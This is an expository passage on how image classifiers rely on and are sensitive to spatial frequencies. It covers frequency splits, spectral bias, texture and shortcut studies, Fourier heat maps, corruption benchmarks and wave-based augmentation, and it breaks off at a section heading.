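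The parallel is strongest in how the two systems respond. In both, one side of the receptive field tends to prefer finer content than the other, and the position of the finer side matters. But the definition of a high-low frequency detector doesn't require one side to tolerate shifts while the other needs a fixed pattern. InceptionV1's LF-factor responds to coarse patterns at many orientations, which suggests that the detectors tolerate some variation on their coarse side too. In the mice, replacing the fixed part with natural patches reduced the response to 55%. Some of those patches may have been too fine for that side, but the exact pattern also seems to matter.

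High-low frequency detectors make up about 6% of mixed3a, whereas about 77% of the sampled mouse neurons had the frequency bias. It seems likely that many V1 neurons have a mild form of the preference and that only some of them, if any, are as specialised as the network's units.

Researchers could make the comparison much more direct by applying the mouse procedure to InceptionV1. They could generate 20 varied images for each of the fifteen detectors, measure how much each side tolerates shifts, and test the detectors on the same bird-shaped gratings. This would need no animals or predictive model, because the network's responses can be calculated exactly. The complementary experiment would be to show the gratings to mice.

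If the resemblance is real, photographers' habits can't be the whole explanation, because the mice saw photographs only during the experiment. A more plausible common cause is that neighbouring surfaces often have textures of different fineness, both in photographs and in a mouse's surroundings.

There is very little evidence that the feature is built in a similar way in mouse visual cortex. Ding and colleagues examined wiring using MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings from a mouse's visual cortex with a map of the connections between its neurons. They analysed 706 connected pairs, each with one of 19 sending neurons and a neuron that received its signals. The receiving neurons tended to be more tolerant of image changes than the sending ones. The researchers' index of tolerance increased from sender to receiver by an average of 0.16 for connected pairs and 0.14 for pairs that came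 close enough to connect but didn't.

This is consistent with the old idea that the brain builds tolerant cells from less tolerant ones, but the difference is small and is based on only a few sending neurons. The result also doesn't show whether a two-part neuron receives one group of inputs for fine textures and another for coarse patterns, as the network's detectors do. Ding and colleagues hope that more complete maps will show how several inputs together produce the two-part structure.

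Mice can use texture to separate objects from backgrounds, but the behavioural experiments that Ding and colleagues cite focused on differences in orientation or phase. It isn't known whether mice also use differences in frequency, or whether they would do worse without these neurons. A first step would be to train mice to find a shape that differs from its background only in frequency. If the mice could learn the task, researchers could silence the neurons with the strongest frequency bias and see whether performance falls more than it does after silencing an equal number of other neurons.

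## What it means for a classifier to rely on high frequencies

The claim that a whole classifier, not just a few of its units, relies on high frequencies can mean at least four different things. Researchers sometimes treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

| Claim | What it is about | Direct test |
|---|---|---|
| High frequencies carry information about the label | The images | Train a classifier on high-passed images and test it on new high-passed images |
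| Correct answers depend on high frequencies (frequency reliance) | One trained classifier | Remove the band and measure the loss of accuracy |
| Noise at high frequencies disrupts the answers (noise sensitivity) | One trained classifier | Add noise in the band and measure the loss of accuracy |
| People cannot see the high frequencies | Human vision | Show people the filtered images |

Reliance and noise sensitivity are the easiest two to confuse. Suppose a very simple classifier summarises the low frequencies of an image as a number x_L and the high frequencies as x_H, then computes the score

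s = w_L · x_L + w_H · x_H

and answers "bird" if the score is positive. In ordinary images x_L is +10 for birds and −10 for everything else, while x_H is +0.1 or −0.1. The weights are w_L = 1 and w_H = 4. Removing the high frequencies changes the score by only 0.4, and removing the low ones changes it by 10. But noise of size 1 changes the score by 4 if it is in the high band and by 1 if it is in the low band. This classifier relies almost entirely on low frequencies and is still more sensitive to noise at high ones.

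The other claims can also hold separately. Training only on blurred photographs does not teach a classifier to use the detail in feathers, even if that detail would identify the species. A classifier may also depend on the fine lettering of a watermark that people can easily see.

### Splitting images at a radius

The best-known argument that classifiers use high frequencies comes from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They split each image x into a low-frequency part x_l and a high-frequency part x_h. If z is the image's Fourier transform, with zero frequency at the centre c, then

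z_l(i, j) = z(i, j) if d((i, j), c) ≤ r, and 0 otherwise

z_h(i, j) = 0 if d((i, j), c) ≤ r, and z(i, j) otherwise

where d is ordinary straight-line distance. The inverse transform turns z_l and z_h back into images, which add up to the original. The radius r is a frequency in cpi, and the boundary is a circle, whereas Yin and colleagues' filters use squares. On a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image, r = 12 puts about 43% of the waves in the low-frequency part.

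The researchers trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and published eight test images, including a truck, a cat, an airplane and a ship, each split into low- and high-frequency parts at r = 12. The network labelled each original correctly. It also labelled the high-frequency part correctly, although a person can barely make anything out in it. It mislabelled the low-frequency part, which looks almost the same as the original.

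Removing the high frequencies changed the network's answer for these eight images, which is good evidence that it relied on those frequencies. The experiment also shows that the network can sometimes predict the label from the high frequencies alone. But Wang and colleagues selected the images to illustrate their point, so the results don't show how often this happens. The experiment also doesn't test noise.

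As a check, the researchers also divided images using singular value decomposition, a standard method for separating an image's dominant patterns from its minor ones. They found far fewer examples of the same effect, which they take as a sign that the network uses something more specific than random noise.

### The accuracy-robustness corollary

Wang and colleagues use the split to argue that accuracy and robustness can conflict. Their argument has two assumptions:

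- A1: people perceive only x_l, while a convolutional network perceives both x_l and x_h.
- A2: for a given network f, there is an image x for which f(x) ≠ f(x_l).

Suppose people would give an image the same label if its high frequencies were removed. A classifier may still learn to use those frequencies, because training rewards any way of predicting the label correctly. This isn't the same as overfitting, because a high-frequency pattern may also occur in new images of the same class.

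The corollary is that the network can't be both accurate and robust on the image x in A2. Robustness here means giving the right label to every image within a distance ε of x, where ε is assumed to be larger than the distance from x to x_l. The researchers omit the proof, but it is short. If f(x) is wrong, the network isn't accurate on x. If f(x) = y, then f(x_l) ≠ y by A2. Since x_l is within ε of x and its correct label is still y, the network isn't robust on x.

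The proof is valid, but its conclusion is weaker than "accuracy trades off against robustness" suggests. It concerns a single image, so it gives no reason to expect more accurate networks to be less robust on average. It also isn't specific to frequency, since it would still work if x_l were replaced with any nearby image that people label the same way and the network labels differently.

The condition on ε is also hard to meet. In a 32-pixel-wide image that is dark in its left half and bright in its right half, removing everything above 12 cpi changes the pixels beside the central edge by an eighth of the brightness step. If the step is half the full brightness range, that change is about 6% of the range, twice the per-pixel limit of 8/255 that Wang and colleagues use for adversarial training. The corollary wouldn't cover this image at that limit.

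A1 can't hold for every radius, because a small enough r leaves only a blur. Wang and colleagues partly concede this in their object detection experiments, where they acknowledge that some of the blurred objects may be unclear to people too. With r = 128, a detector's average precision fell from 35.6% on the original photographs to 27.5% on the low-frequency parts. In 1,684 images, however, the detector recognised some objects better after the filtering, for no reason apparent to the researchers.

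### Training on one part of the spectrum

Wang and colleagues trained networks on only the low-frequency or only the high-frequency parts of CIFAR-10 images to compare how well each part generalises. They rescaled the filtered images to the usual range of pixel values, then tested the networks on ordinary, unfiltered images. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

| r | Low part: training accuracy | Low part: ordinary test images | High part: training accuracy | High part: ordinary test images |
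|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.7% | 61.7% | 98.9% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 97.9% | 71.5% | 97.7% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 97.9% | 75.2% | 98.0% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 98.4% | 77.1% | 93.8% | 12.8% |

The experiment can't show that high frequencies contain almost no usable information about the label, because the training and test images differ. A network trained on the high-frequency parts has never received low frequencies as input, but the test images contain a great deal of them.

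Suppose the simple classifier from earlier is trained only on images in which x_L is zero. Training never changes w_L, because the adjustment to a weight is proportional to its input. If w_L stays at a random starting value of −0.3 while w_H grows to 20, a high-passed picture of a bird scores 20 × 0.1 = 2, which is correct, but an ordinary picture of the same bird scores 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1, which is wrong. The classifier's accuracy would be 100% on high-passed test images and 0% on ordinary ones.

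The reverse mismatch does much less harm. If training on low-passed images leaves w_H at −0.3 and sets w_L to 0.2, an ordinary bird scores 2 − 0.03 = 1.97. Low frequencies are much stronger than high frequencies in natural images, so we would expect part of the large gap in the table even if both were equally informative about the label.

High training accuracy doesn't settle whether high frequencies carry information either, since a network can memorise its training images. The direct test is to filter the training and test images in the same way. Yin and colleagues did this with high-passed ImageNet photographs and found that classifiers do far better than chance. The two results are compatible because the high frequencies carry information, but a network that has learned only from them fails when the low frequencies are restored.

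A mismatch between training and test images also complicates tests of reliance. In *Frequency and Scale Perspectives of Feature Extraction*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023) removed everything above 45 cycles per image from 224-pixel ImageNet images, and a standard network's accuracy fell from about 73% to 53%. A network trained from scratch on images filtered this way reached 70.6%. The lost information therefore accounts for only two or three points of the twenty-point drop, and the rest comes from how the first network had learned to use the images. That is still reliance on high frequencies, but it doesn't mean that the task requires them.

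Training also affects how much a network relies on high frequencies. Wang and colleagues tried mix-up, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. The network was about as accurate on ordinary images as one trained with their standard set-up, but it correctly classified the high-frequency parts of many more images. Larger training batches, by contrast, made networks less dependent on high frequencies.

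### Sensitivity follows the training images

Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, arguing that convolutional networks are most sensitive to low and middle frequencies because natural images have most of their energy there.

Their theory begins with a simplified network that has no rectifiers. A convolution in the image is a multiplication in the Fourier transform, so such a network has, in effect, a separate weight for each frequency. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty of strength λ on large weights. In the simplest case, with one layer and a squared-error loss, the best weight for a frequency is approximately

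v ≈ τ/(τ + λ) · v₀

where τ is the variance of the training images at that frequency and v₀ is the best weight without the penalty. If λ is 1, a frequency with a variance of 9 keeps 90% of its weight, while one with a variance of 0.1 keeps only 9%. Weight decay therefore works against solutions like the one in the first example, where the weaker band had the larger weight.

The theory predicts that deeper networks have a stronger preference for the frequencies that are common in the training data. The researchers tested these predictions on real networks with rectifiers by measuring how much a tiny change at each frequency altered the output. Networks trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images were generally less sensitive to higher frequencies. When the researchers removed the lowest frequencies from the training images, the networks' sensitivity shifted towards the remaining frequencies. Stronger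 weight decay made the networks' sensitivity match the frequencies in the training images more closely, and in most cases greater depth did too.

Networks trained on high-passed images were still sensitive to the lowest frequencies, which they had never received. The theory didn't predict this sensitivity. It could help explain the failures in Wang and colleagues' table, but not quite in the way the simple classifier suggests. Godfrey and colleagues found that in many cases the sensitivity was lower before training than after, so it wasn't just left over from the random starting weights. They think rectifiers, small filters and pooling are more likely causes. A 3 by 3 filter, for instance, has too few weights to treat each frequency separately.

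These findings are compatible with the eight CIFAR-10 images because Godfrey and colleagues measured an average response to tiny changes, which is a form of noise sensitivity, while Wang and colleagues removed whole frequency bands from selected images. The theory's predictions can fail in networks such as ResNet-18 that have residual connections, which let signals skip layers. They also failed when the researchers used a contrastive objective, which trains a network to give related images similar representations. Godfrey and colleagues warn that sensitivity to tiny changes is only a small part of robustness and doesn't cover corruptions.

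### Learning order and the other meaning of frequency

Wang and colleagues also looked at which frequencies a network learns to use first. They trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and another with shuffled labels, which it could fit only by memorising images. The second network needed 300 passes through the data to reach a training accuracy similar to the first network's after 100. During training, the researchers measured both networks' accuracy on low-passed versions of the training images.

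When trained on true labels, the network got about 40% of the images right at r = 4 after a single pass. When trained on shuffled labels, it barely learned to label such images. Wang and colleagues conclude that a network trained on true labels learns low frequencies first, and that one trained on shuffled labels treats all frequencies alike. The first conclusion fits the data well. The second is less certain, because a network that has memorised exact images might fail after any large change to them, whatever its frequency. Applying an equally large change of another kind would help distinguish these explanations.

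Researchers often connect this order of learning with *spectral bias*, the tendency of neural networks to learn low-frequency functions first. In spectral bias, "frequency" means response frequency, which is how quickly the network's output changes as its input changes. *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this from image frequency, the spatial frequency discussed so far.

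The standard demonstration of spectral bias doesn't involve images. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a network to reproduce a curve made of ten sine waves,

λ(z) = Σᵢ Aᵢ sin(2πkᵢz + φᵢ)

with frequencies kᵢ of 5, 10 and so on up to 50. The network learned the slower waves first, even when the faster ones had larger amplitudes. In a later experiment with handwritten digits, the researchers added waves to the target values the network had to predict, leaving the digits unchanged. Slowly varying noise in the targets did more harm than rapidly varying noise.

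A function can depend on high image frequencies and still have a low response frequency, or the reverse. If a network's output is proportional to the strength of a 16 cpi grating in the image, it depends only on fine detail, but its response frequency is low because it changes smoothly as the grating gets stronger. If the output is instead the sine of 1,000 times the image's average brightness, it depends only on the lowest image frequency but swings up and down with tiny changes in brightness. Spectral bias would favour learning the first function, even though it uses the higher image frequency.

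Li, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training*, describe both meanings of frequency and say that networks learn from low to high in both. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with artificial images that is strong evidence against this as a general rule for image frequency. Wang and colleagues made four datasets, each with one class whose images contained only one band of frequencies. ResNet-18 learned to recognise that class first in every dataset, even when its band was the highest of the four.

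Networks therefore seem to learn first from whichever image frequencies best distinguish the classes. In natural photographs these may often be low, which would explain the CIFAR-10 result, but there are exceptions. The same group trained a network on ten ImageNet classes and found that it learned zebras and hummingbirds fastest. Zebra pictures have unusually high energy at middle and high frequencies, while hummingbird pictures have unusually little across almost the whole spectrum, perhaps partly because their backgrounds are blurred.

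### Texture, shape and frequency

A related claim is that classifiers are biased towards texture. In a 2019 experiment, Robert Geirhos and others made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Convolutional networks tended to name the texture, while people named the shape. Many readers take this to mean that networks prefer high frequencies.

Texture and high-frequency content overlap but aren't equivalent. The stripes of a zebra that fills the picture are a texture with a fairly low frequency in cycles per image. Moving the camera closer to a brick wall lowers the frequency of its texture, but it is still a texture. The outline of a sharply focused bird is part of its shape, yet it contains high frequencies because all sharp edges do.

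Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, criticise the original experiment on three grounds. The supposed textures included colours and pieces of outline. They covered the background as well as the object, so texture took up more of the image. And people answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

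Instead of making cues compete, Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time. They showed 800 images from 16 categories to networks and to 20 people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from a list of words. To disrupt shape, the researchers cut images into a grid of squares and shuffled them, using a 3 by 3 grid for global shape and a 6 by 6 grid for local shape. To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves strong edges. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each kept:

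| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| ViT (a vision transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% |
| CLIP (a transformer trained on images and text) | 96% | 76% | 95% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. But comparing columns isn't entirely fair, because by their own measures, shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left only 18% of an image's shape information, while the bilateral filter left 52% of its texture. A stronger texture filter would probably have lowered accuracy more. Comparisons within a column are safer, and the basic ResNet-50 lost much more accuracy than people did when the filter weakened texture. It may therefore depend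 on texture more than people do, even if it depends more on local shape than on texture.

The filters also show why frequency can't be used as a substitute for texture. The bilateral filter left about half of the images' high-frequency energy, so it weakened both texture and high frequencies. But shuffling preserved all of the high-frequency energy and still reduced the basic ResNet-50 to 28% of its accuracy. The network needed fine detail in the right arrangement, which energy alone doesn't measure.

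### Frequency shortcuts

Shunxin Wang and colleagues study a narrower kind of reliance, which they call a *frequency shortcut*. This is a small set of frequencies that is enough for a network to recognise a class, even though a person wouldn't use it alone. To find one, they removed each frequency in turn from a class's images and measured how much the network's loss increased. They then kept the 5% of frequencies whose removal increased the loss most.

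ResNet-18 still recognised 80% of zebras when the images kept only the 5% of frequencies selected for that class. When the researchers applied the same filter to other classes, the network labelled about 12% of those images as zebras. They count this combination as a sign of a shortcut. Another network, trained on images with altered textures to encourage the use of shape, recognised 98% of Siamese cats from the frequencies selected for them, but it also labelled 55% of the other images given the same filter as Siamese cats. The researchers describe the cat shortcut as based on shape, so shortcuts aren't limited to texture, and they can include both low and high frequencies.

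A heavily filtered image is unlike anything in the training set, so the false positives may instead occur because the network usually labels strange images "Siamese cat". Repeating the test with randomly chosen sets of frequencies would show how much of the effect depends on the particular 5%.

Searching for shortcuts one frequency at a time would take almost a year of computing for all of ImageNet. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, reduced this to about nine days by testing random groups of frequencies and repeatedly dividing the best groups into smaller ones. They found shortcuts in convolutional networks and transformers. In the most extreme case, ResNet-18 recognised 66% of ordinary pictures of window screens, but 94% when the pictures were reduced to a small set of frequencies.

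This criterion counts correct answers for the class but not false positives. That is a particular problem for window screens, because an image rebuilt from a few waves can look like a mesh whatever it originally showed.

The networks generally did better on classes with shortcuts than on other classes when tested on ordinary photographs and on images with corruptions such as noise and blur. They did worse on classes with shortcuts when tested on cartoons, paintings and other renditions, which change the texture. The researchers call shortcuts an explicit cause of texture bias, but this evidence compares classes that may differ in other ways. Removing the shortcut from the training images and repeating the test would be more convincing.

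### Frequency content inside transformers

Several studies from 2026 measure frequency inside vision transformers. Kitessa and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, tested whether a simple linear model could read an image's frequency content from the activity of CLIP and of DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels. They divided the spectrum into 12 bands and predicted the share of the image's energy in each. The average correlations between predicted and true values on ImageNet were:

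| Model | First stage | Middle layer | Last layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, larger version | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| CLIP, smaller version | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| DINOv2 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The linear model predicted frequency content best from the middle layers, in every band. This shows that the information is available there, but the classifier may not use it to identify objects. The linear model may also have worked indirectly, because if hummingbird pictures tend to have little energy, activity that represents "hummingbird" helps to predict the energy without recording any frequencies. The test also doesn't measure where in the picture the fine detail is.

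Other studies measure the frequency content of the representations themselves. *HAFI-VLM* (2026) reports that for each of CLIP, DINOv2 and a transformer trained on labelled images, the pattern of frequencies across layers is nearly the same on six quite different benchmarks. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) examines the later stage where a language model processes the visual information. In one of the three designs it compares, the representations had more high-frequency content for documents and charts than for ordinary photographs, and this content dropped sharply in the final layers. The image encoder may therefore process frequencies in much the same way for every task, while the language model adapts more to the input.

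Removing frequencies from the input tests reliance more directly. Zhang and colleagues did this with several convolutional networks and two transformers, ViT and Swin. In both kinds of network, accuracy came mostly from low and middle frequencies, and it fell rapidly as the researchers removed frequencies below 28 cpi. The useful band differed between classes and shifted with the size of the object. When the researchers enlarged a picture of a spider, the network needed lower frequencies to recognise it.

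## Measuring sensitivity one frequency at a time

The simplest way to test a classifier's sensitivity to noise is to add a wave with a single frequency to its images. In 2019 Yin and colleagues did this with frequencies across the spectrum and charted the classifiers' errors. They used the charts, which they called Fourier heat maps, to explain why training a classifier to resist one corruption can make it worse at handling another.

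### The Fourier heat map

The procedure for images of N by N pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1, is:

1. Choose a frequency (u, v) and draw its grating U, scaled so that the squares of its pixel values add up to 1.
2. Multiply the grating by a fixed strength s and a random sign r, either +1 or −1, and add it to a test image. In a colour image, give each colour channel its own random sign.
3. Cut off any values below 0 or above 1, classify the image and record whether the answer is wrong.
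4. Do the same with many other images. The share of wrong answers is the error rate for (u, v).
5. Repeat for every frequency and plot the error rates as colours, with zero frequency at the centre.

Apart from the cut-off, the altered image is

X′ = X + r · s · U

Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, write the grating explicitly as a cosine wave. In the notation used here, it is

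U(x, y) = (√2/N) · cos(2π(ux + vy)/N − π/4)

The phase of π/4 is convenient because the squares then add up to exactly 1 at every frequency, including zero.

For CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues used a strength of 4, so the stripes rise and fall by 4 × √2/32, or about 18% of the full brightness range. For ImageNet they used 15.7, which gives about 10%. Stripes of this size are easy to see, but people can still recognise the object behind them. A 32-pixel image has about 500 distinct waves, so testing each one on 1,000 images takes about half a million classifications.

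The map is laid out like a picture of a spectrum, with low frequencies in the middle. If error rates are low in the middle and high everywhere else, the classifier tolerates slow changes in brightness but fails when the stripes are finer. Some published maps stop short of the Nyquist frequency. The main ImageNet maps end at 31 cycles in each direction, where the wavelength is still about 7 pixels.

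Every wave has the same strength, but natural images generally have less amplitude at higher frequencies. If amplitude is proportional to 1/f, a wave at 16 cpi is eight times as strong relative to the image's own content at that frequency as a wave at 2 cpi. This may explain some of the extra error at high frequencies. The map also measures how sensitive the classifier is to noise at each frequency, not how much it relies on the image's content there.

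### How training changes the map

Yin and colleagues first trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on heavily filtered photographs. Low-pass filtering reduced the pictures to blobs of colour, but accuracy was still above 30%. High-pass filtering left detail that people can barely see, and accuracy was about 50%. Guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. Accuracy fell much faster when the researchers removed low frequencies than when they removed high ones.

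They then compared three networks trained on CIFAR-10: one with standard training, one with adversarial training, and one with Gaussian noise augmentation. This augmentation adds random noise to the training images, with a new standard deviation between 0 and 0.1 each time.

The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Noise augmentation and adversarial training greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the very lowest. On ImageNet, noise augmentation had a similar effect.

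The researchers also tested the networks with random noise limited to part of the spectrum, keeping its total strength the same each time. The standard network had less than half the error rate of the other two when the noise contained only a 3 by 3 square of the lowest frequencies, but it did far worse than they did when the noise contained high frequencies.

Yin and colleagues conclude that noise augmentation and adversarial training make networks use low frequencies more. The maps alone can't establish this, because a network might tolerate high-frequency noise while still using high-frequency detail. Better evidence comes from a network whose input passes through a low-pass filter, so it can't use that detail. It did better than the standard network on noise and most kinds of blur but worse on fog and lowered contrast, a pattern similar to that of noise augmentation.

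### Why protection against noise can make fog worse

To find a corruption's frequencies, Yin and colleagues averaged the amplitudes of the difference between each corrupted image C(X) and its original X:

average of |F(C(X) − X)|

Noise has much more high-frequency content than natural images do. Blur removes fine detail, so a blurred image also differs from the original largely at high frequencies. Fog and lowered contrast change an image mostly at low frequencies.

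The result for contrast follows from simple algebra. Lowering contrast moves every pixel towards the average brightness m, so C(X) = m + c(X − m) for some c below 1. The difference is then

C(X) − X = −(1 − c)(X − m)

which is a faint negative of the image. It has mostly low frequencies because the image does. In proportion to what was there before, lowering contrast weakens every frequency equally, so "low-frequency corruption" is a slightly misleading name for it.

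The researchers tested their networks on CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark that applies common corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five levels:

| | Standard | Noise augmentation | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96% | 94% | 87% | 92% | 97% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 83% | 74% | 78% |
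| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 80% | 88% | 76% |
| Motion blur | 81% | 77% | 80% | 86% | 85% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% | 82% | 95% |
| Lowered contrast | 82% | 57% | 77% | 69% | 95% |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77% | 83% | 81% | 83% | 86% |

Noise augmentation raised accuracy on shot noise by 24 percentage points, but lowered it by 18 points on fog and 25 on contrast. These results fit the explanation well, because a network that has learned to depend on low frequencies should lose more accuracy when a corruption changes them. Motion blur is an exception. It removes fine detail, yet noise augmentation slightly lowered accuracy on it.

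On ImageNet, a mild high-pass filter that removed only the very lowest frequencies raised accuracy from 57% to 65% on fog and from 44% to 49% on reduced contrast, but lowered it from 45% to 40% on Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10, a similar filter lowered accuracy on every corruption, though by less on fog than on noise.

### Mean corruption error and AutoAugment

Average accuracy is one way to summarise a benchmark like this. Another is mean corruption error, or mCE, which compares a classifier f with a baseline f₀:

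mCE = (1/K) · Σₖ [ Σₛ Eₖ,ₛ(f) / Σₛ Eₖ,ₛ(f₀) ]

Here K is the number of corruptions and Eₖ,ₛ is the error rate for corruption k at severity s. Lower scores are better, and researchers usually multiply the result by 100 so that the baseline scores 100.

Average accuracy and mCE can disagree. With the standard network as the baseline, noise augmentation raised average accuracy from 77% to 83%, but its mCE was 98, barely better than the baseline's 100. Its error rate was 0.24 times the baseline's on shot noise but 2.8 times the baseline's on fog, because the standard network made so few errors on fog. Adversarial training raised average accuracy to 81%, but its mCE was 108, worse than the baseline. mCE also depends on which network is the baseline. Researchers usually use AlexNet for ImageNet-C, the corresponding benchmark for ImageNet, so those scores aren't comparable with these.

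AutoAugment did best on both measures, with an average accuracy of 86% and an mCE of 64. It trains a network on a varied mixture of image transformations, which its inventors selected to improve accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed the transformations for brightness and contrast because the benchmark tests those directly. The network still did better than the standard one on every corruption except pixelation. However, its heat map showed that it was more sensitive than the standard network at some frequencies.

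This is good evidence that the trade-off between noise and fog isn't inevitable. It is weaker evidence for the frequency explanation, because AutoAugment changes the training images in many ways at once.

### Where matching the spectrum fails

If frequency were the whole explanation, training on low-frequency noise should protect a network against fog. Yin and colleagues tested this with "fog noise", random noise with the same typical amplitude as the fog corruption at every frequency. The heat map improved at low frequencies, as expected, but accuracy on real fog fell at every level of severity:

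| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 96% | 95% | 94% | 91% | 74% |
| Training on fog noise | 91% | 87% | 81% | 72% | 46% |

The researchers suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because natural images have most of their content at low frequencies.

Another reason is that noise can match a corruption's amplitude without matching its relationship to the image. Suppose an image contains a broad wave of amplitude 10 and fog halves the contrast. The difference between the clear and foggy images has amplitude 5, with its crests over the wave's troughs, so the wave weakens but stays in the same place. Random noise of amplitude 5 could instead strengthen the wave to 15, weaken it to 5 or shift it sideways. A network trained on such noise learns to give the wave less weight because it is unreliable. In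 real fog the wave is faint but still reliable, so giving it less weight makes the network do worse on foggy images.

One could test this explanation by computing the fog difference for one image and adding it to another. This would keep the fog's amplitudes and phases but break their connection with the image. If training on these mismatched differences also lowered accuracy on real fog, the connection would be important.

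Later work suggests that training on the right kind of low-frequency change does help. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (Saikia, Schmid and Brox, 2021) trained one network on images with altered contrast to make it robust to fog and similar corruptions, then averaged its predictions with those of a second network that specialised in noise and blur. The pair did better than an ordinary two-network ensemble on corrupted images, without losing accuracy on clean ones.

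For the second network, the researchers also penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring positions in the first layer's output x:

L = Σᵢ,ⱼ |xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ| + |xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ|

On a 100-class version of ImageNet, adding the penalty to an existing augmentation method reduced the average error on corrupted images from 40.9% to 35.9%. But it raised the error on clean images from 11.8% to 14.8%, and made the network worse on fog, brightness and contrast. The trade-off therefore remained within a single network, and combining two networks was a way to avoid it.

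### Adversarial perturbations at every frequency

Yin and colleagues tested the common assumption that adversarial perturbations are mainly high-frequency by attacking their CIFAR-10 networks and taking the Fourier transform of each successful perturbation. The perturbations that fooled the standard network were spread roughly evenly across the spectrum, which gives them much more high-frequency content than natural images have. Those that fooled the adversarially trained network were mostly at low frequencies, much like natural images.

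Several groups had proposed JPEG compression as a defence because it discards fine detail, which may remove a perturbation if the attacker didn't expect compression. But the standard network's heat map shows high error rates at nearly all frequencies, so an attacker who knows about the compression can look for a perturbation among the frequencies it preserves.

Later experiments support this argument. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, attacked Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images, with perturbations of at most 8/255 per pixel. The attacks succeeded more than 79% of the time whether they could use only low frequencies, only high frequencies or any frequency. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) reports that four common attacks on vision transformers worked mainly through low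 and middle frequencies.

An attacker may not need to compute a separate perturbation for each image. Yin and colleagues found that adding certain single waves with a strength of 24 reduced an ImageNet classifier's accuracy to below 10%, although people could still recognise the pictures.

Low-pass filtering can have goals other than resisting an attacker who can adapt to the filter. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) applies blurring and learned frequency filters to CLIP's input to make its mistakes more like people's.

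### Training on waves

A heat map shows which waves make a classifier fail, so a natural next step is to train on those waves. Soklaski and colleagues added them to AugMix, an augmentation method that applies several random chains of transformations to an image and blends the results with the original. They sampled uniformly over frequencies instead of over waves, because most distinct waves in an image have high frequencies.

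The table shows their error rates on CIFAR-10. The last two columns are for single waves of strength 2, first averaged over all waves and then for the most damaging one:

| Training | Clean images | CIFAR-10-C | Average wave | Worst wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.7% | 27.0% | 46% | 88% |
| AugMix | 5.1% | 10.9% | 28% | 83% |
| AugMix with waves | 5.2% | 9.9% | 9% | 15% |

Training on waves was very effective against waves. The test used a phase that the network hadn't seen in training, so it hadn't just memorised the test images. The network also did fairly well at twice the greatest strength it had trained on, averaging 19% error compared with 53% for AugMix alone.

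Adding waves to AugMix reduced the average wave error by about two thirds but the error on ordinary corruptions (CIFAR-10-C) by only one percentage point. AugMix alone had reduced the CIFAR-10-C error by 16 points while hardly changing the error on the worst wave. A better heat map therefore doesn't guarantee a similar improvement on corruptions. Soklaski and colleagues ask how reliable the Fourier perspective on robustness is.

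Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap*, developed a cheaper way to train on waves. They add a different random wave to each colour channel, with weak waves more likely than strong ones. The network classifies these images alongside ordinary augmented images, and training minimises the average of the two losses:

L = ½ · [loss on ordinary augmented images + loss on images with waves]

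Many networks rescale their activity using averages they compute during training, and striped images can distort those averages because their statistics are unusual. The researchers therefore keep separate averages for images with and without stripes. On ImageNet, the method was more accurate than AugMax, which searches for the most difficult combination of transformations, by 1.6 percentage points on clean images and 4.1 points on corrupted ones. It needed about twice the computation of standard training, and AugMax needed about eight times.

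Vaish and colleagues also describe frequency-based augmentations other than adding waves. Some exchange or mix the amplitudes of two images to make a network depend more on phase, and others adversarially perturb an image's frequency components. Most of these methods require several Fourier transforms for every training image, while adding a wave requires none.

### Adding noise to part of an image

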